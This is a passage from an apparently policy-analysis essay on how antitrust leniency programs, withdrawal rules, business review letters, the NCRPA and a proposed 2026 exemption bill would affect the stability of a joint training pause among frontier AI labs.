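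The few pairs that colluded under leniency with a high fine and no detection charged an average of 7.9, not far below the most profitable joint price of 9. Players undercut the agreed price 20 times, and each time the player who did so also reported. Agreements among people who trust each other can evidently survive leniency, but someone who betrays that trust is likely to confess as well.

### What the number of discovered cartels can reveal

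Researchers who study real cartels have to infer the number of hidden ones from something they can observe. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the timing of discoveries. He modeled how discoveries should change when leniency improves, and tested the model on every American cartel indictment and information (a charge filed without a grand jury) over a 20-year span that included the 1993 reform.

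Suppose, for example, that 100 hidden cartels exist, ten new ones form each year, and prosecutors discover 10 percent of the hidden ones annually. They find ten a year, so the total stays at 100. If leniency doubles the discovery rate to 20 percent, they find 20 in the first year. The number of hidden cartels then falls over time to 50, and discoveries return to ten a year. If leniency also discourages new cartels, so that only six form each year, discoveries eventually fall to six. A sudden rise in discoveries therefore suggests better detection, and a later fall below the original level suggests that leniency is deterring new cartels.

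Miller concluded that the data were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. But his method has no comparison group, so anything else that changed after 1993 could affect the result. Leniency cases might also keep prosecutors too busy to find other cartels themselves, and the resulting fall in discoveries would look like deterrence.

According to Bigoni and colleagues, Steffen Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Commission introduced leniency in 1996. His data ended in 2003, too soon to show much about the revised program the Commission adopted in 2002. His result may differ from Miller's as much because of the rules as because of the companies, since a program's terms can determine whether anyone uses it. The original American program of 1978 also attracted little interest before its reform.

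### Profit margins and mergers

Another way around the problem is to study the profits of all firms, whether or not anyone has accused them of collusion. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, followed 54,189 firms in 63 countries and territories from 1990 to 2012. Countries passed leniency laws at different times, so the researchers could compare firms in places that had just passed one with firms in places that had not.

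One study found that a leniency law reduced gross profit margins by 14.8 percent of their average level. A reduction of that proportion would lower a 30 percent margin to about 25.6 percent. The laws also led to more cartel detections.

A country might pass a leniency law along with other reforms, or when its industries are already becoming more competitive. Dong and colleagues therefore also matched each firm with one of similar size in the same industry, in a country with a similar income per person but no leniency law yet. Separately, they looked at leniency laws in the foreign countries that a firm's industry exported to. Both comparisons gave consistent results. Most of the firms had probably never belonged to a cartel, though, so the average cannot show how many cartels broke up or how quickly.

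Companies also responded to leniency laws by buying other companies. The annual value of mergers rose from 0.6 to 1.3 percent of firms' prior-year total assets. When suppliers announced mergers after a leniency law passed, the share prices of their likely customers fell, which suggests investors expected the merged companies to charge more. Some firms seem to have merged with competitors instead of continuing to collude with them.

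AI labs could do something similar. A lab that bought a rival could stop both companies' projects without conspiring with anyone, although competition authorities would have to clear the purchase first. OpenAI's old promise to assist a safety-conscious project that was close to success would also be easier to keep if both projects belonged to the same company.

### When companies confess

According to Sokol, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, Jun Zhou and Dennis Gärtner studied 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that companies often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed, rather than racing to confess. In Gärtner's theoretical model, by contrast, firms report immediately under some conditions.

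The two findings are compatible if an active cartel is worth more to its members than immunity. If labs also confessed only after their agreement had collapsed, leniency would be more likely to expose a failed pause than to break up a working one. The European data cover only cartels that the Commission discovered and punished, so they could miss agreements that never formed because firms feared an early report.

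Confessing does not always end a company's interest in collusion. FREE Policy Brief's *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences* considers whether some firms have learned to use leniency strategically. One of its examples is the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, which received seven leniency reductions. The European Commission found that the company had taken part in nine cartels. In the experiments, by contrast, a betrayed pair almost never colluded again. A company with many products can join cartels with different partners in different markets, but a frontier lab has few possible partners.

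### The decline in leniency applications

By January 2019 competition lawyers were discussing a perceived decline in leniency applications, and Competition Policy International (2019) published a collection of articles about it. Donald Klawiter called for a "renaissance" of the American program, while Alexandros Papanikolaou argued that leniency would remain essential in the European Union. The editors also asked whether leniency would stay effective if conspirators stopped leaving written records that could prove their intent.

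A fall in leniency applications is as hard to interpret as a rise in discoveries. It could mean that leniency has deterred cartels so well that fewer remain to report. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, doubted this in October 2021, saying it would take "a very hopeful view of human nature" to believe that cartels were almost gone (quoted in Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*).

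The other explanation is that private damages and the cost of applying in many countries have made confessing too expensive. If so, the experiments overstate the temptation to confess, because their players could report for free or for one point.

The new American rewards for whistleblowers may have started to reverse the decline. The small rise in markers that Sean Farrell saw in the Division's New York office suggests they have, but it is not evidence about the rest of the country.

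### Students and AI labs

Money was the only measurable motive for the students in these experiments. None of the studies tested leniency on an agreement meant to prevent harm to outsiders. Executives who believed a pause was preventing a disaster would have a reason to keep it that the students lacked, and fines might scare them less. But executives who thought the danger was exaggerated would have no more reason than the students to stay loyal.

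The players also had very little chance to build trust. In the games that lasted more than one round, they were anonymous, had a minute or less to talk and could exchange only proposed prices, so they could not promise to punish cheating or explain why they had broken an agreement. Bigoni and colleagues note that other experiments have found collusion more stable when people can talk freely, partly because they can threaten and scold one another. AI lab executives know each other and can negotiate for months, so the experiments probably underestimate how long a pause among them could last.

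In another respect, the experiments make cooperation easier than it would be among AI labs. The software showed every player the relevant prices at the end of each round, so nobody could cheat for long without the others noticing. A lab might hide a training run for months, and outside evaluators would have to find it.

In the experiments, a single student also made all of a firm's decisions, whereas two chief executives who trusted each other completely would still have to trust each other's staff.

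## How the design and legal status of a pause change the incentive to report

Labs can choose how to set up a pause and whether to seek official approval first, though they cannot screen one another's staff. These choices affect the incentive to report the agreement differently from the incentive to resume training. Publishing the agreement can make a confession worthless, but it does not stop a lab from secretly restarting a training run. An auditor who would catch the secret run also collects evidence that a prosecutor could use.

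| Arrangement | Effect on reporting | Effect on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication of terms | Leaves little to trade for immunity | Lets more people recognize a breach |
| Separate conditional pledges | Leave nothing to confess if they are truly independent | Let any lab resume when it likes |
| Common auditor | Creates records and another possible informant | Makes secret work harder to hide |
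| Favorable business review letter | Makes federal charges very unlikely | Lowers the cost of staying in but punishes nobody for leaving |
| Cooperation statute of 1984 and 1993 | Covers joint testing but not the pause itself | None |
| Statutory exemption, as proposed in 2026 | Leaves a reason to report only hidden commercial motives | Lowers the cost of staying in but punishes nobody for leaving |
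| Legal duty to pause | Leaves nothing to confess | Makes resuming illegal |

### Publishing the terms

In a secret pact, only a few executives and lawyers may know what the lab has promised, so engineers assigned to a forbidden training run might not know it breaks the pact. If the terms are public, everyone who works on the run can recognize the breach, and any of them could tell a journalist. Publishing the terms therefore discourages a lab from resuming training as well as from reporting the pact, although a lab could use published thresholds to design a model just below them.

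Publishing a signed contract makes private suits easier, because the contract would prove the kind of agreement that the *Buist* plaintiffs have to infer. Every lab would be exposed to triple damages, and none could reduce them by confessing. That prospect might stop cautious labs from signing, but it would give those that did sign no reason to report the others.

### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

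A lab can try to avoid an agreement by announcing the conditions under which it would choose on its own to pause. Anthropic came close to this in its June essay, quoted by Felstead, where it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If each rival independently adopted the same policy, none would have promised the others anything, so there would be no crime for leniency to cover.

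Pledges of this kind can deadlock, because each lab waits for the others to stop. It would help if each lab instead pledged to stop when an independent tester finds a particular dangerous capability in any frontier model. But if several labs published matching pledges in the same week, after private meetings, a court might infer that they had negotiated a deal, as the *Buist* plaintiffs already do from the September statements. Even a pledge that no rival takes up could draw scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has brought civil cases against companies for inviting competitors to collude.

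Pledges do little to stop a lab from resuming development, since a lab that changes its policy breaks no contract. They may be enough when the danger is moderate and each lab would slow down if it expected the others to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both racing and restraint are stable in this case. Pledges are much weaker when one lab could gain a lasting lead.

### Verification and the evidence it creates

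Felstead calls the overlap between what makes a pause work and what proves an agreement "the real quagmire". But some records are more dangerous than others. A log showing that a lab's computing cluster stood idle in March proves that the lab stopped, but not why. If one lab tells another that its own model has failed, and the second confirms that it has stopped too, those messages are much better evidence of a promise between them.

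Labs could therefore keep detailed records of their own conduct and share as little as possible with each other. Each could promise the auditor to stop when its own model fails, without promising to stop when a rival's does. If the auditor gave every lab the same test, labs with similar models would stop at about the same time. But a lab whose model narrowly passed could continue and pull ahead, which a joint pause is supposed to prevent.

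Felstead also raises the possibility that a common auditor could act as a standard-setting body. Since 2004, federal law has given such bodies rule-of-reason treatment for developing standards. The law does not give participating companies the same protection, so it would help the auditor more than the labs.

Destroying evidence to obstruct an investigation is a crime, so labs can't solve the problem by deleting files. A statute protecting labs that could prove they had paused in good faith would solve it, because the auditor's records would become the labs' defense and the labs would have good reason to keep them.

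### Withdrawing without seeking leniency

A lab that regrets joining a pause can withdraw without confessing. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal price-fixing case, the Supreme Court held that a member can withdraw from a conspiracy by acting against its purpose and communicating this in a way reasonably likely to reach the other members. The trial judge had told jurors that a defendant must either notify every other member or go to the authorities. The Court found this instruction too strict because openly competing again could also be enough.

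By that standard, a lab that publicly announced a new training run would probably have withdrawn. A lab that restarted training in secret would not have, because its rivals would still believe it was keeping the agreement. Going quiet and skipping meetings would not be enough either.

A lab that wants to keep pausing for its own reasons will find it harder to show that it has withdrawn, because its visible behavior doesn't change. It could end its commitment in writing to the other labs and the auditor, stop exchanging test results, and record an independent decision about its own models. It should also be free to end the pause without consulting anyone, and evidence of a decision that departed from the old terms would help.

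The Supreme Court set out the effects of withdrawing from a conspiracy in *Smith v. United States* (2013), a drug case. Withdrawal ends a member's responsibility for what the others do afterwards and starts the five-year limitation period for prosecuting that member. The defendant has to prove the withdrawal. Private plaintiffs normally have four years to sue for damages, though concealment or a government case can extend that.

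Withdrawal does not undo the original offense. The other labs can still report the lab that left, prosecutors could charge it for having joined, and customers could hold it jointly liable for triple damages on earlier losses. EU law similarly lets a company end its participation by distancing itself from the cartel, provided the other members understand that it has left. The European Commission can still fine it for the time it belonged.

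A withdrawal letter may also start the race to report that it was meant to avoid. Rivals would reasonably infer that the sender's lawyers were worried, and one rival might report first. A lab that intends to seek leniency should normally contact the Antitrust Division before writing to anyone else, because the Division may want its help with a covert investigation.

### Business review letters

Labs could ask the Division for a business review letter before they start a pause. In the letter, the Division says whether it currently intends to challenge the proposed conduct. The labs would have to describe the whole arrangement in writing, and the Division could approve it, object to it or decline to answer. The department's rules let the Division change its mind later, but they also state that it has never brought a criminal case after a favorable letter when the applicant had disclosed everything.

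A favorable letter would remove most of the incentive to report the pause in the United States. The Division would already know the terms, and immunity would be of little use to a lab because charges over the pause would be very unlikely. The letter would not cover an undisclosed side deal on prices, so a lab could still gain by reporting one.

The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or foreign authorities. Labs would still face triple damages from customers, with no leniency to reduce them. An unfavorable letter would be worse than none, because if the labs then stopped work within weeks of one another, their rejected request would be key evidence against them.

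Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that business reviews often take months, too long for researchers who need to discuss an urgent risk. This is a good objection for a newly discovered vulnerability but a weaker one for a pause, because labs could submit the tests, triggers and conditions for resuming well before any model failed. The agencies can also move faster. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

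### The cooperation statute of 1984 and 1993

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual damages for the conduct disclosed.

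According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the amended law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), defines joint ventures broadly enough to cover much of the work around a pause, including experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output and, with narrow exceptions, terms that limit what members research outside the venture. Labs could register a joint testing program, but the Act would not protect their promise to stop training when a model failed.

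Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow output restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, through a transparent and time-limited process that officials could review. This would change the incentive to report, because every lab that registered would get single damages from the start, without having to confess. The amendment would not stop labs from resuming, because the Act does not enforce the promises that venture members make to one another.

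### The exemption that senators proposed

A bill introduced in July 2026 would directly exempt some joint pauses. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, first tried to add the exemption to the annual defense bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 prints their amendment, which the Senate left available for a later vote. Representative Bob Latta had offered nearly the same text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

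Both amendments covered the exchange of "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but not clearly the agreement to delay, which is what section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Schiff and Banks introduced as a separate bill on July 23, fixes this by expressly allowing companies to "coordinate or enter into agreements" that delay or limit the development, training or release of AI.

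The agreement's only purpose must be to reduce one of six kinds of security risk. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and autonomous self-improvement that could lead to such harms. Before starting, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice that identifies the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they don't have to wait for approval.

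Suppose four labs discover that their newest models can improve themselves without human help. They send a notice and halt large training runs for six months, and a subscriber sues. Each lab then has to prove that it acted in good faith and that any part of the action with another purpose was insubstantial. A lab whose finance chief had welcomed the pause as a way to cut spending could have trouble proving this.

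Under this law, an informant could offer the Division something useful only if a lab had used safety as a pretext. The Division would already know about the pause from the notice, which it could use only to seek an injunction, so an honest lab would gain almost nothing by confessing. A dishonest lab could still lose its protection if there were evidence that its motive was commercial.

The bill would also give a lab that disliked the pause a new way to try to end it. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement if it was reasonably likely to increase the security risks overall, for instance by letting a hostile country catch up. A lab could lobby the Attorney General to seek such an injunction without confessing to anything.

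Legal protection makes resuming less attractive too, because a lab that keeps pausing no longer risks a new penalty each period. In the worked example, legal protection raises the value of keeping the pause from 35 to 50, while resuming is worth 36. The pause would fail only if the payoff from resuming exceeded 30, compared with 15 when the pause is illegal and leniency is available. But the bill has no penalty for a lab that breaks its commitment, and no provisions on inspections.

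The exemption would not apply abroad, and the bill keeps the labs' notices confidential. The European Commission might therefore treat the pause as a secret cartel unless the labs published the terms or sent the Commission the same notice.

Supporters have mostly promoted the bill for other reasons. Rep. George Whitesides, a House sponsor, introduced it chiefly as a defense against foreign companies that copy American models by training on their outputs. An article in Just Security argues that the bill would also let labs jointly delay releases so the government could test models for longer, and that its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The writers are not neutral, since their institute advised the sponsors, but the bill does constrain companies by placing the burden of proof on them.

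Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. An exemption was still a proposal on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies needed one.

### What officials have offered so far

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the main federal guidance on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), their reasons included the guidance's outdated methods and safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. The agencies also criticized the guidance for failing to address technologies such as AI, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) noted in its own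 submission to their 2026 joint inquiry.

That inquiry could produce new guidelines, but even the submissions that favor safety work do not necessarily favor a pause. The Mercatus Center wants coordination on safety testing to be judged under the rule of reason and, where appropriate, given safe harbors. In a16z (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would protect AI evaluation and the sharing of information about misuse, but wants exchanges of plans for future output and innovation to remain "highly suspect". Labs could hardly negotiate a pause without discussing those plans.

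Guidance would help most with the risk of federal prosecution. It would not stop a customer or a state from suing, as Just Security points out. Guidance on cybersecurity left the same gap. The agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

Officials' statements in 2026 were discouraging. In April Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360 reported that the administration later dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging".

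FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson was also suspicious of the request, but he might still accept guidance. Felstead notes that Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the decision to withdraw the 2000 guidelines.

The White House has meanwhile persuaded the companies to accept more oversight. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

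Those commitments could make a later pause easier to verify, since the auditors would be in place for a reason unrelated to any pact among labs. But neither those commitments nor any official step taken by early December 2026 authorized labs to pause together, and the president's support would not change that. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval of oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how they could obtain it.

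### A legal duty to pause

A statute requiring labs to stop when a model reached a specified capability would remove the reason to report, because obeying it would not be a crime. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The speed limits that Amodei outlined in November would work this way if Congress made them binding.

A legal duty to pause would also address the risk that a lab resumes training, which an antitrust exemption alone cannot do. A regulator could inspect data centers, demand records and fine a lab that continued training. An employee who discovered a secret training run could report it to an agency, and the report would help preserve the pause. The law would have to require restraint rather than merely encourage it, because labs that privately agreed to do more than the law required would again have an agreement that one of them could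 confess in exchange for leniency.

Labs can campaign for such a law together. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), even when the companies hope the law will hurt their competitors. That protection covers a request for a mandatory pause but not an agreement to start pausing while Congress considers the law. A domestic mandate would leave foreign developers free to continue, so the safety benefit would depend on how far behind they were.

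### Who should decide whether labs can pause together

Felstead favors a narrow mechanism for safety coordination rather than a general exemption for AI companies. It would include conditions to keep companies from using it as a cover for ordinary collusion. He worries that without it, labs will avoid even useful cooperation, because their lawyers have to consider years of litigation as well as the chance of losing.

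Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too propose a way to structure safety talks. The *Buist* plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together how fast a whole industry moves, even if the executives are sincere. The four defendants could set limits that suited their own models, and their customers and smaller developers would have no vote.

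Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and that accepting safety as a justification would invite many other justifications. Another preferred direct regulation of frontier AI. Given these objections, a mechanism that requires labs to notify the government and prove their purpose is easier to defend than one that relies on public trust in the labs.

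Some critics might argue that a pause does not deserve to last if a member's report could end it. If the labs' agreement really concerns safety, they should be willing to show prosecutors all of it, and a report would reveal nothing damaging. A pause that ends when the agreement is exposed probably depended on hidden terms, which the public is better off knowing about.

That argument is persuasive against a secret side deal on prices, but it fails to distinguish exposure from prosecution. Leniency rewards the first lab to confess, whatever the agreement was for, and under the per se rule a court would not consider whether the pause had prevented harm. An honest lab could willingly publish every document and still report first, for fear that a rival would do so and leave it facing charges. If the pause collapsed for this reason, that would be stronger evidence about the effect of the penalties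 than about the labs' motives.

The critics would have a stronger case if labs had a reliable way to get approval. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, for example, labs that refused to notify the Division would have to explain why they accepted legal risk instead of filing a confidential notice. Until such a process exists, prosecutors and the public cannot tell from a lab's decision to report whether the pause was honest.
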